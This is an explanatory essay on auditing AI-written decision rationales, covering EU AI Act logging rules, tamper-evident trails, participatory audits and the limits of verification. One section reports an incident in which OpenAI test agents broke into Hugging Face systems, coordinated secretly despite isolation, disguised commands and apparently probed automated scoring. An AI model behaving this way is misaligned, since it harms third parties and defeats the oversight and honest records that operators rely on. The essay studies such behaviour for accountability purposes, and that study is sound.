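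If the search missed paragraph 6, the list of passages won't contain it. The reviewer then has to compare the list with the full collection of documents the software searched, which is possible only if the council kept a copy of that collection as it stood in May. If the exception was in a guidance note that nobody had added to the collection, the trail will contain no reference to it, and only someone who already knows about the note can discover the omission.

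An omission can also go unnoticed even when the audit trail makes it discoverable. Suppose the search returns 20 passages for each case and the average letter quotes two of them. In 10,000 letters, the assistant will have left out 180,000 passages, most of them for good reason. Software can list them all in seconds, but a person or another model has to decide which would have changed a decision.

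### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act makes some logging compulsory for *high-risk* systems. This category covers AI in certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the text as the EU amended it in July 2026. Three articles deal with logs:

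- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
- Article 19 requires the *provider*, which is usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
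- Article 26 sets the same minimum for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.

Other laws, particularly those on data protection, can override the six months. Six months is also short for a decision that someone may challenge. A log of the woman's refusal in May could disappear in November, just as she appeals. The council would have trouble arguing, however, that six months suited a system whose decisions people can appeal.

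For most systems, Article 12 gives the purposes of the logs but doesn't specify their contents. It doesn't mention rationales, retrieved passages or hash chains. For remote biometric identification, however, the logs must at least include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Depending on how regulators interpret the general wording, a council might comply with the Act and still be unable to reconstruct a letter.

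The phrase "under their control" may leave another gap. A council often uses one company's software running on another company's model, and each of the three holds part of the record. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, so that contract may determine whether anyone can assemble the full record. Under Article 21, the authorities can demand access to a provider's logs with a reasoned request, but these articles give the applicant no such access.

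None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

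Systems already in use on the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the council were in the EU and its assistant counted as high-risk, the council might not have to keep any of these logs for almost four more years. The regulation also allows the EU's AI Office to order a company to retain data, but only for systems it supervises. These are mainly systems built by the developer of the underlying model and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

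### What outsiders could learn from OpenAI's records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders can reconstruct from records of such an incident. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, the contents of a message board that the agents had used without permission, and further data on request. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

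They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. The two sides agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to the conclusions.

From these records, the researchers concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They also concluded that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. The researchers could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and put the main events in order. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

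They also tested whether the collection was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the collection captured only a little over 90% of that activity.

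The council could use the same method by picking 100 posted letters at random and looking for each one in its trail. If all 100 are there, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of its letters are missing from the trail, because with 3% missing the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. The method requires two independent records of the same events, so it wouldn't reveal missing search results, for which the council has no second record.

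The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered or deleted messages in any important way, but couldn't rule it out. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised the command it ran as a different one. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more ambitious forgery might have left no sign in the transcript. A hash chain wouldn't have helped with these entries, because they were false from the start and the chain would have preserved them exactly.

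The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the incident. The model made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. METR says it can't rule out that the model lied in some of its analysis. METR is suitably cautious about motive, saying only that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

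The agreed scope excluded some questions, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the assessment informed the company's own analysis, but METR's researchers did not see that report before publication or check its claims. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings.

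### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

The text of letters takes up little storage space. If the form, passages, instructions and letter for one case take up 30 kilobytes, 100,000 cases take up 3 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The council could save more space by storing each version of the rules once and recording only which paragraphs the assistant received. But Ojewale and colleagues warn that systems that run continuously can generate millions of records, which nobody can use without software to summarise and search them.

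Analysing the records can cost far more than keeping them. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models in six days, or roughly $300 for each transcript, although the credits also covered analysing the message board and running experiments. Those transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so a council's letters would cost much less to analyse.

A trail also creates a second copy of sensitive information. The woman's record includes her address and her father's disability, and anyone who gains access to the trail can read similar details about thousands of other people. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal text as possible, but removing it makes the rationale harder to check. A reviewer who can't see that she moved to care for her father won't realise that paragraph 6 applies.

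One compromise is to put only hashes in the chain and keep the text in a separate store with stricter access. The council can then delete the text when data protection law requires it, and the chain remains valid. Once the text is deleted, nobody can recover the letter from the trail, but if the woman kept her copy, she can show that its hash matches the entry. Hashing alone doesn't hide short or predictable text. Someone with a list of residents could hash every name and see which hashes appear in the trail. The council can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each name before hashing it.

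Auditors can also check one person's record without seeing anyone else's. Chen and colleagues, whose system tracks the data used to train a model, use a *Merkle tree* to do this. Software turns each entry into a short code, called a hash, then hashes the codes in pairs until only one is left. An outsider holds that final code. To check an entry, an auditor needs the entry and one neighbouring code from each level of the tree, or about 20 codes for a million entries. The final code stays the same size as the full log grows.

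Staff have privacy interests too. A trail that records who approved each letter, and how quickly, would let a manager monitor them. Ojewale and colleagues say that the existence of logs shouldn't be used to justify surveillance of workers or users, and that access to the logs should itself leave a record.

Companies may refuse to share records that reveal how their products work. For example, OpenAI limited METR's published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, while the private version had more than 100. The AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. It also protects trade secrets when a system's original provider has to share information with a company that has adapted the system.

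Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company could work around such objections by publishing hashes and signed summaries instead of the records. If the council's supplier published a hash of the assistant's secret instructions every month, an auditor could confirm that the instructions hadn't changed between May and November. But the auditor couldn't tell from the hash whether they included a rule to refuse anyone with less than a year's residence.

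## Letting affected people trace and challenge a rationale

The woman whose grant the council refused has more reason than anyone to look for a missing paragraph. She also knows that she moved to care for her father, which a hurried reviewer might overlook. But she can't check the audit trail, because only the council's staff, auditors and regulators have access to it.

A *participatory audit trail* is an audit trail that the people affected can read, add to and challenge. This is a working definition, because papers from 2026 alone use "participatory provenance", "participation ledger" and "clause-level provenance" for overlapping ideas. Most of these papers concern public consultations and group discussions, where a model summarizes many people's comments. Such a summary resembles a rationale because a government may use it to justify a policy, and because it can leave out evidence.

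The word "participatory" can cover very different amounts of power.

| Power | What the woman could do | What the council could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | See that the search returned paragraph 6 | Leave the refusal as it is |
| Contributing | Add a note that she moved to care for her father | File the note unread |
| Contesting | Demand a review and a written answer by a deadline | Answer her and refuse again |
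| Changing the outcome | Go to a tribunal that can order payment | Appeal, if the law allows it |

A council that offers only the first of these could call its trail participatory. For AI in medicine, *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes a stricter minimum. People must be able to find out that a system is in use and must have a say before anyone decides its purpose. At least one named party outside the team that runs it must be able to trigger a formal review. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI projects, adds that public registers of algorithms need stable versions and a route for disputes. Even these conditions only allow a decision to be reopened, and someone else still decides whether to change it.

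### Linking each clause to its sources

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) gives the most detailed design for contesting a text. It responds to the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts a joint statement from a group's opinions and revises it using their criticisms. In tests with more than 5,700 participants, people often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Zaghouani objects that participants can't trace which comments shaped which phrases, or contest the result, and proposes a five-step remedy.

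1. Software splits the statement into clauses of 10–25 tokens.
2. A model scores how closely each clause matches each person's contribution.
3. The system removes the likely sources, generates the clause again and measures how much it changes. Zaghouani calls this *knockout regeneration*.
4. Software records any places where participants refer directly to one another.
5. The system combines the similarity scores and the removal tests into a confidence score, which the developers calibrate against human judgements.

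People can then query the record in both directions. Someone reading a clause can ask where it came from, and might learn that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced it, with a confidence of 0.78 ± 0.09. A participant can ask what her contribution influenced. The second query would be more useful for detecting omissions. If the council used such a system, a reviewer could select paragraph 6 and find that it had influenced nothing in the letter.

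As with duplicate sources, the removal test can miss the influence of comments that repeat each other, which are common in consultations. Suppose 300 of 5,000 people ask for wheelchair-accessible buses, and the statement includes their request. The system could report to each of them that their comment had no influence, because removing it alone would not change the statement. To measure the joint effect of the 300 comments, the software would first have to determine which comments belonged to the group.

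Zaghouani also proposes a penalty for leaving out important criticism. For a statement s with clauses c,

Erasure(s) = Σ weight(x) × (1 − max sim(c, x)),

where the sum covers every contribution x flagged as an important critique, and sim measures similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A critique with a weight of 0.85 whose closest clause scores 0.52 adds 0.85 × 0.48, or about 0.41. The system then looks for a statement that balances this penalty against coverage, diversity and the endorsement it expects. But similarity scores of this kind respond strongly to topic. A clause that rejects wheelchair-accessible buses may score well against a comment that asks for them, so the system could reverse someone's view and record it as represented.

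Each participant can challenge three clauses per round, giving a reason of up to 100 words. Software offers two or three alternative wordings, and a human facilitator handles disputes that remain, with a target of four hours. People from under-represented groups get up to

3 + 2(1 − p)

challenges, where p is their group's share of the participants. Zaghouani illustrates the process with an imagined discussion of transport among 200 people, of whom 12 argue for disability access. Their share is 6%, so the formula gives each of them 4.88 challenges. Rounding up to five, the group has 60 challenges and everyone else has 564. Participants can also force reconsideration of a text, but the suggested threshold is 20% of those active, which these 12 people could never reach alone.

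The design also depends on most participants not making challenges. Zaghouani estimates four hours of facilitator review for 5,000 participants. That allows nearly five minutes per challenge if one participant in a hundred makes a single challenge, but less than a second if everyone makes three, unless the software settles almost all of the 15,000 challenges.

This design has not been tested. Zaghouani proposes a trial with about 750 people in five groups, including one that can't see the links and another that can't make challenges, at an estimated cost of $11,000–15,000. The trial would help show whether seeing a text's sources makes people trust it more or less, which the proposal leaves open.

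### Turning a complaint into a lasting test

A successful challenge to one letter doesn't help the next carer who applies. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a Participation Ledger for AI used by cities and other public bodies. The ledger is meant to give a complaint a lasting effect beyond the case that prompted it. It links each contribution to a change in the system, and each change to a test that the organisation can run again.

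In the council's case, the contribution is the woman's complaint. The change might be a new instruction telling the assistant to look for exceptions before refusing anyone. The test is an invented application from a carer with seven months' residence, which the council runs on every new version of the assistant. If a later version refuses the application, an authorised community representative can issue a *capability voucher*, a formal request to stop using the assistant for residence decisions until the council fixes it. People whose tests catch such failures earn credits, which the council can convert into pay.

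The tests are more informative than the links because they show how the assistant behaves before and after a change. A link from a complaint to a change records what the system's maintainers claim to have changed in response, and Mushkani doesn't present it as proof of cause. The council could have planned the new instruction anyway and credited the woman afterwards, which would be post-rationalisation by people. A voucher has force only if the council has agreed to obey it, for example in its contract with the supplier.

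To see what such a ledger would add, Mushkani compared its required fields with the public documents of four urban planning projects. One had collected more than 42,000 annotations on images of public spaces.

| Information | Reported | Partly reported | Not specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the project recruited people | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Who played which role | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Consent and privacy terms | 0 | 4 | 0 |
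| Compensation | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Links from contributions to changes | 0 | 3 | 1 |

None of the projects fully documented how people's contributions had changed the system. Three didn't publish payment terms for participants, though they may still have paid them. The ledger has had no real trial. Mushkani checked only that sample entries fit the data format, and gives no evidence that a public body would honour a voucher.

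### Canada's consultation on artificial intelligence

In 2025, Canada's innovation department asked the public for written views on a national AI strategy. It sorted the responses with several language models, had staff review the sorting at several stages, and used the results in drafting its official report. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) compared the report's six-sentence summaries of two topics, education and trust, with 5,253 responses. The responses came from 2,861 people, 2,392 of whom had answered on both topics.

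The audit uses *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, 3,072 of them here, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Let eᵢ be the embedding of response i and sⱼ the embedding of summary sentence j. The coverage of the response is

c(i) = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ).

The cosine, cos, is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. A response therefore gets the score of whichever summary sentence is closest to it. Mahajan classed a response as excluded if its score was below

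τ = c̄ − σ,

where c̄ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. This excluded 16.9% of responses on education and 15.3% on trust.

These overall percentages are almost meaningless. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the average. If the government had written a much better summary that raised every score by 0.1, the threshold would have risen by 0.1 too, and the audit would have excluded the same people.

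The differences between groups are more informative, because the threshold doesn't determine who falls below it. Software sorted the responses into clusters with similar content. On trust, 88.1% of the responses in a cluster expressing distrust of oversight of AI fell below the threshold. On education, 78.6% of those in a cluster critical of educational technology did. In one favourable cluster, 0% did. The order of the clusters stayed the same when Mahajan moved the threshold, and the same clusters were at a disadvantage with two other embedding models.

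A low score still doesn't prove that the summary hid anyone's view. The summary on trust mentioned strong scepticism and calls for strict regulation, so a reader would have known that distrust existed. Mahajan gives the example of a summary turning "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". This lowers the score, although the summary has arguably only generalised. Mahajan treats low coverage as a reason to investigate. The evidence that a view was hidden is somewhat stronger for the summary on education. According to a model's assessment of how that summary handled disagreements, it included the workforce-skills side but left out the criticism of educational technology.

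A later version of the paper no longer supports its most striking claim. The April version compared each summary with six responses picked at random, repeated this 2,000 times, and found that the official summaries had 9.1% and 8.0% lower coverage. But a whole response can be much longer than a summary sentence and touch on more subjects. The abstract of the later version, reproduced by The Living Library, reports a comparison with random text of the same length. In that comparison, the official summaries had higher average coverage, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model.

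The later abstract still reports that low coverage was concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrusted technology and its oversight. It also reports that extracts from the responses, with no more words than the official summaries, gave better coverage both on average and among the worst-covered responses. The test used responses that were not used to choose the extracts. Some of the gap in coverage could therefore have been avoided without a longer summary.

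Another argument in the April version is weak. About 77% of the key phrases in the education summary came from participants, but only 13% of participants' key phrases appeared in the summary. Mahajan considers this imbalance inconsistent with good-faith compression. But participants had used 2,272 different key phrases and the summary had room for only 30, so even a fair summary would take nearly all its phrases from participants and omit most of the phrases they used.

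The audit also can't show that AI caused the omissions, because people reviewed the sorting and took part in the drafting, and there was no version written without AI to compare. Mahajan had also removed about 150 responses identified as French, so the results don't show how well the summaries represented people who wrote in French.

An open-source tool that accompanies the paper lets participants check whether a summary represented them, but the answer is unreliable for individuals. Other embedding models gave the same classification as the main one for 86–91% of responses. If the main model and another model each exclude 16% of responses, only about 57–72% of those the main model excludes are also excluded by the other. A person told that the summary did not represent her could easily get the opposite answer from a different model.

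### Systems that keep people's own words

A simpler link connects each item in a summary to a participant's exact words. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a working system for the EU's consultation on its planned Digital Fairness Act, a revision of consumer law. A model extracts positions and arguments from the submissions, and a dashboard shows each one with a verbatim quotation so that officials can check it against the original submission.

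Attaching a quotation to every extracted item guards against invented views, but it can't reveal an argument that the model skipped. The organisation that made the argument would have to spot the omission itself. A consultation team could help by also publishing the passages from which the model extracted nothing.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* warns that models may under-represent minority views in summaries and that the order of the comments can bias the result. A team could look for these problems by shuffling the comments, running the model several times and checking for views that appear in only some of the summaries. The study also warns against leaving this comparison to a model, because model judges agree only weakly with people.

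Public note-writing gives the drafting to models and the judgement to people. On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X publishes the method that selects the notes, called Community Notes. At its core, it predicts how rater u will rate note n as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, and iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software infers from past ratings. iₙ rises when people from both sides find the note helpful, and X displays the note once iₙ is high enough. If only one side likes the note, the last term accounts for the high ratings and iₙ stays low.

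In July 2025, X began a pilot that lets AI programs also write notes, while people continue to rate them, so a model can't publish a note that raters reject. But raters see only the note and its links, and may not know what the model left out. If developers train their programs on the ratings, they create the incentive that Wen and colleagues studied, under which models learned to win approval without becoming more accurate. Models can also write notes faster than volunteers can rate them. The people a post or note concerns have no special standing, so this is public review more than review by those affected.

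### Many auditors and one theorem

*TRUST* extends the idea of shared review and backs it with a theorem. The system splits a model's chain of thought into small segments and sends each to several auditors, who may be people, language models or simple programs. The auditors commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's, so they can't copy each other. A segment passes if enough of them approve it, and the whole chain passes if the weighted total of passed segments is high enough. The system records the votes on a blockchain and pays or fines the human auditors according to how they voted.

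In the paper's example, using more auditors makes the majority vote more reliable. Of the human auditors, 10% are malicious and always vote wrongly, and the rest make mistakes 30% of the time, so each vote has a 63% chance of being right (0.9 × 0.7). A majority of five such auditors is right about 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99% of the time.

The theorem requires the expected total to clear the pass mark by a safe margin:

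μ − W ≥ √(½ σ² ln(λT / ε)).

In this condition, μ is the expected total, W the pass mark, σ² the variance of the total, λT the number of audits in the period and ε the highest acceptable chance of failure. More audits or a smaller ε require a larger margin. If the condition holds, the chance of a failed audit during the period is at most ε. Further conditions on the payments make honest auditors very likely to profit and malicious ones very likely to lose money.

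These results rest on the strong assumptions that the auditors make mistakes independently, the designers know the error rates, and the computer programs are never wrong. If 101 auditors all share the misconception that a disabled person must receive a particular benefit, their votes provide no more evidence than one vote. The guarantee also covers only one kind of error. According to the summary in an April 2026 follow-up to *TRUST*, it bounds the chance that a *valid* chain of reasoning fails its audit when up to 30% of human auditors are malicious. Applicants are at least as worried that an invalid chain will pass.

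Measured accuracy was far lower than the theory might suggest. On 200 samples with known answers, the system was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority of models and 67.7% for the best single model. When the researchers flipped a fifth of the votes, it was right 63.4% of the time. In a separate test of whether models favour their own reasoning, its accuracy was only 34.1%. Results looked better in a small trial with people, but the participants were 15 doctoral students in computer science and the trial used only ten mathematics problems.

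The payments also reward lazy auditors. In the paper's example, an auditor receives 6 for a correct vote and pays 8, at most half of the time, for a wrong one. An honest auditor who is right 70% of the time can expect at least

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0

per segment. The paper estimates that 70–85% of segments are correct anyway. If the figure is 80%, someone who approves everything without reading it can expect

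0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 = 4.0.

The profit theorem doesn't exclude this, because it assumes that malicious auditors always vote wrongly. The researchers propose planting segments with known errors to catch people who approve everything.

Dividing the reasoning into segments protects the developer's secrets, because each auditor sees only a small part, but it is also a drawback for an applicant. An auditor who receives only the step "seven months is less than 12" would rightly approve it, and nobody would see enough of the reasoning to ask about paragraph 6. The system also gives the woman no role of her own, since it treats the user as the recipient of the audited result.

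### The right to an explanation

European law gives affected people a legally binding right, though it is more limited than any of these designs. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists. It applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

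The Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. If the council were in the EU, its heating-grant assistant might well qualify. But the high-risk rules for these listed uses don't apply until December 2027, so the woman probably couldn't rely on Article 86 before then. Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law, such as data protection law, already grants the same right, and legislation can make exceptions.

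Even if she could rely on Article 86, the council might reply that its assistant compared her length of residence with paragraph 4 and that an officer approved the result. That would be accurate but would repeat the omission in the original letter. It is debatable whether an exception that nobody applied counts as a "main element" of the decision. Article 86 entitles her to an explanation that she can use in an appeal under other rules, but not to a new decision or the list of passages that the assistant received. She would need to know enough to notice if the explanation was incomplete.

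### Who takes part

People who write briefly or unusually may be easier to miss. In the Canadian data, 154 people fell below the threshold on both topics, compared with about 54 expected if the two results were unrelated. Short responses scored slightly lower than longer ones, and assertive responses scored slightly higher. Some of this may come from the measure, since a short text gives an embedding less to match, but people who write briefly would still be at a disadvantage if officials relied on the scores.

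Learning for Sustainability's *AI can produce the record of participation without the participation* counts the evening meetings, long documents and formal submissions that participation requires as unpaid labour that was never evenly shared. AI can reduce this work by translating documents or putting them into plain language, but an audit trail can add to it. Few applicants would read 20 retrieved passages to find the one that matters, and those with the least time may have the most at stake. The council could make this easier by listing the exceptions to the rule it applied and asking applicants, for example, whether they moved to the area to care for a disabled relative.

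An adviser or a carers' charity can do more than a single applicant, because a charity that has seen 50 refusals will notice that paragraph 6 is missing sooner than someone reading her first. If the charity can add the paragraph to the trail once and have it attached to every similar case, later applicants won't have to discover the rule themselves. This is probably the best argument for letting people add to the record as well as read it.

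Organised groups can also abuse such access, for example by flooding a consultation with copies of one comment or challenging every clause they dislike. Zaghouani proposes flagging sudden bursts of submissions and suspiciously similar wording, with a right of appeal. Mahajan removed near-identical responses as coordinated spam, though there were only two on each topic. Neither filter can separate honest campaigns from dishonest ones. If a charity gives 400 carers the same template letter, the filter may treat 400 real complaints as one, while a lobbying firm can get past it by having a model reword its letter 400 times.

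Someone then has to answer the challenges. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern discussions that use AI. A council that bought an assistant to save staff time may be reluctant to use that time to review the assistant's letters.

Privacy limits how open the trail can be. The woman should be able to see her own file, but her neighbours shouldn't learn about her father's disability from it. Pseudonyms may not be enough to hide who someone is. In the transport discussion, a clause about wheelchair-accessible vehicles would be traceable to a group of only 12 people, and anyone who knew them might guess who wrote contribution 47. Zaghouani acknowledges that such links may discourage people from speaking candidly. Mushkani warns that organisations could use a ledger to track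 or punish critics, and that a permanent record can conflict with a person's right to withdraw. For projects on Indigenous languages, *Voices in the Loop* recommends letting communities request redactions, which protects them but prevents later readers from checking the redacted material.

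## Why no guarantee covers rationales at scale

Every check described so far can find faults in some rationales, but none can certify that all the letters a council issues are free of invented content, invented reasons and misleading omissions. The argument that this is more than a shortage of good software has five premises:

1. Someone outside the organisation sees only inputs, outputs and rationales.
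2. A faithful process and an unfaithful one can produce the same record.
3. Completeness concerns everything a rationale leaves out, and deciding what is relevant takes judgement.
4. Access to a model's internals doesn't yet give a complete account of its reasons.
5. A model trained for approval can learn to exploit whatever check it faces.

Together, these premises explain why nobody can give the guarantee today, but they don't rule it out in the future. Only the claim about identical records has a mathematical proof, and that proof rests on assumptions that a council or regulator could change.

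### What an outsider can see

The woman whose grant the council refused has her application, the decision and the letter. She can't rerun the assistant, and she would have to lie to apply again with a different postcode.

Other people can see more than the applicant can, which is the main objection to starting from her position. METR's researchers read agents' transcripts inside OpenAI, and anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose developer publishes its parameters. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) suggest in *XAudit* that a company could give a confidential model to a trusted third party, who would run an auditor's queries on it. An outsider is therefore limited by access, which a law or a contract can widen. But the applicant then has to trust the insider's report, much as she had to trust the letter.

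### Why one explanation can't rule out a hidden reason

Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) proved that a person who sees one decision and one explanation can't rule out a hidden reason if the provider is willing to lie. They compare the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of the colour of their skin but gives a reason they are likely to accept, such as wearing white shoes.

In this model, a program C makes a yes-or-no decision from facts it may legitimately use (x_l) and facts the provider wants to hide (x_d). The provider deceives the user in three steps.

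1. It computes the real decision from everything it has: y = C(x_l, x_d).
2. It finds a second rule, C′, that uses only the legitimate facts and gives the same answer in this case: C′(x_l) = y.
3. It sends the user the decision y with an honest explanation of C′.

The user can check that the explanation fits her own details and agrees with the decision, and it passes both checks. A suitable C′ always exists. The crudest returns y for her exact details and the opposite for everyone else. Less suspicious rules are also easy to find. If every legitimate rule is paired with its reverse, which swaps each yes and no, exactly one rule in each pair gives y for her, so half of all legitimate rules would serve as cover.

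In one example, a club turns away people in disguise if they are over 60 and admits them if they are younger. It tells an older person that it doesn't admit people in disguise, and a younger one that it does. Neither explanation mentions age, and neither person has reason to doubt what they were told.

The proof is about programs that sort cases into two classes, but its central step also applies to a language model's letter. If the assistant refused the woman because of her postcode, the 12-month rule could serve as C′. The proof assumes a dishonest provider, but a model that post-rationalises can produce the same record without anyone intending to deceive.

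A council has less freedom than a bouncer because it can't make up a rule for each applicant. If it must quote its published rules and software verifies the quotations, C′ has to be one of those rules. The council can't plausibly refuse someone who has lived in the district for ten years and meets every other condition, whatever her postcode. It can therefore hide its real reason only when a published rule appears to justify the refusal, or when officers have discretion. The woman's case is one of these, as long as nobody mentions paragraph 6.

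Some faulty rationales can also be detected because their steps don't support their conclusion. *RAudit* checks for such contradictions without using the correct answer. In one experiment, confident but wrong hints reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on school mathematics problems from 96.2% to 90.2%. The model had often reached the right answer and then changed it to match the hint. After an audit identified weaknesses in the reasoning, accuracy rose to 96.6%. A false rationale that is consistent with its answer contains no such contradiction, and the rule C′ is consistent by design.

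### What repeated queries can find

An outsider who can ask more than once has a better chance of detecting a false reason. If the bouncer refuses one person for wearing white shoes and admits another in white shoes, the shoes weren't the full reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an *incoherent pair* if they have the same legitimate facts but receive different decisions. Any program that uses the hidden facts must have at least one such pair, because otherwise changing those facts would never change a decision. Testing every possible input would therefore always expose the deception, but realistic programs have far too many inputs for that.

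To estimate how much work it would take to test a sample instead, they trained 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They replaced some sensitive facts in real customers' profiles with those of other customers and counted how often the credit decision changed. They then estimated how many pairs of profiles a tester would have to try to have a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one.

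| Facts replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 |

The counts in the last column are rough. If a share p of pairs is incoherent, the chance of finding none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 1% gives about 1,700 pairs for sex and status and 106 for all four facts, fewer than the paper reports. It also gives a smaller count for employment than for age, whereas the paper reports a larger one.

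An auditor with permission to run the assistant could try 2,555 pairs without much trouble, but outsiders would find it much harder. In *The Bouncer Problem*, an earlier version of the paper, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) note that a provider can limit queries or ban people who send too many. They suggest that users could pool their observations, as researchers did when studying Uber's prices with 43 accounts, though pooling would create a privacy problem.

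Severe discrimination is easier to find. Suppose the council approves 50% of applicants from one postcode and 40% of otherwise identical applicants from another, and everyone approved from the second would also be approved from the first. Changing only the postcode would alter 10% of decisions, so testing 44 pairs would give a 99% chance of finding at least one changed decision. A search that finds nothing makes a large influence unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the postcode has no influence.

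Queries can't answer some questions about a model. Yadav and colleagues call a property *testable* if any two models that give the same output for every input must both have it or both lack it. Whether a decision is sensitive to a particular fact, such as the woman's postcode, is testable. How a model adds 36 and 59 is not, because a program that carries the 1 and a program that combines a rough estimate with a last digit give the same sum for every pair of numbers. Repeated queries can therefore test whether a rationale is faithful in the sense of naming the facts that mattered, but no number of queries can test whether it is faithful in the sense of describing the model's internal procedure.

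Audits need far fewer queries when explanations are truthful. For one simple type of model, a single query is enough if the explanation correctly gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Yadav and colleagues tested a decision tree trained on income data. When they could see the path the tree had followed, they needed 11 queries on average to find that gender affected the result, compared with 248 with random testing.

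These savings disappear if the company may be lying, because the auditor then has to verify the explanations. For one common type of explanation, this takes more queries than ignoring the explanations and testing the decisions at random. If the company answers every query with a different model from the one it uses on the public, the auditor cannot detect the switch from the replies.

### Deciding what is missing

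To check a letter for omissions, someone has to judge which of the passages it doesn't quote would change the reader's conclusion.

The best objection is that the council's rules form a closed list with explicit cross-references. Paragraph 6 begins "Paragraph 4 does not apply", so software could require any letter that quotes paragraph 4 to include every other paragraph that mentions it. If the software had the complete and current rules, this would guarantee that every letter showed all the exceptions that refer to the cited rule by number. This check would have helped the woman, and it needs no language model.

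The guarantee covers only passages linked by cross-references. A guidance note that says "carers may apply from their first day in the district" doesn't mention paragraph 4, so the software wouldn't include it. A person would recognise it as an exception because they know that the same applicant can't both need 12 months of residence and be allowed to apply on their first day. The council could rewrite its guidance so that every exception names the rule it modifies. That is sensible for a small scheme, but nobody can impose it on medical research or on 5,000 consultation responses.

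Sending the applicant every document avoids omissions but leaves her to do the reading. A model may be good at picking out the relevant ones for her, but its accuracy would be known only as an average. Relevance depends on the case, the reader and the rest of the evidence, and nobody has defined it precisely enough to build an error-free test, though nobody has proved that software can't judge it reliably.

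### What looking inside a model adds

Someone with full access to a model can run it as often as they like, read the numbers it calculates at each step, and change those numbers to see whether the answer changes. Le Merrer and Trédan's proof doesn't apply to them. The limit on testability doesn't either, because two programs that give identical answers can differ visibly inside. This is the strongest reason to expect that access to internals will eventually be enough.

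Examining a model's internals has so far provided only partial evidence. Anthropic's tracing captured only a fraction of the computation behind one sum, and the results in 2026 show that it is also hard to connect what investigators find inside a model to the words it writes.

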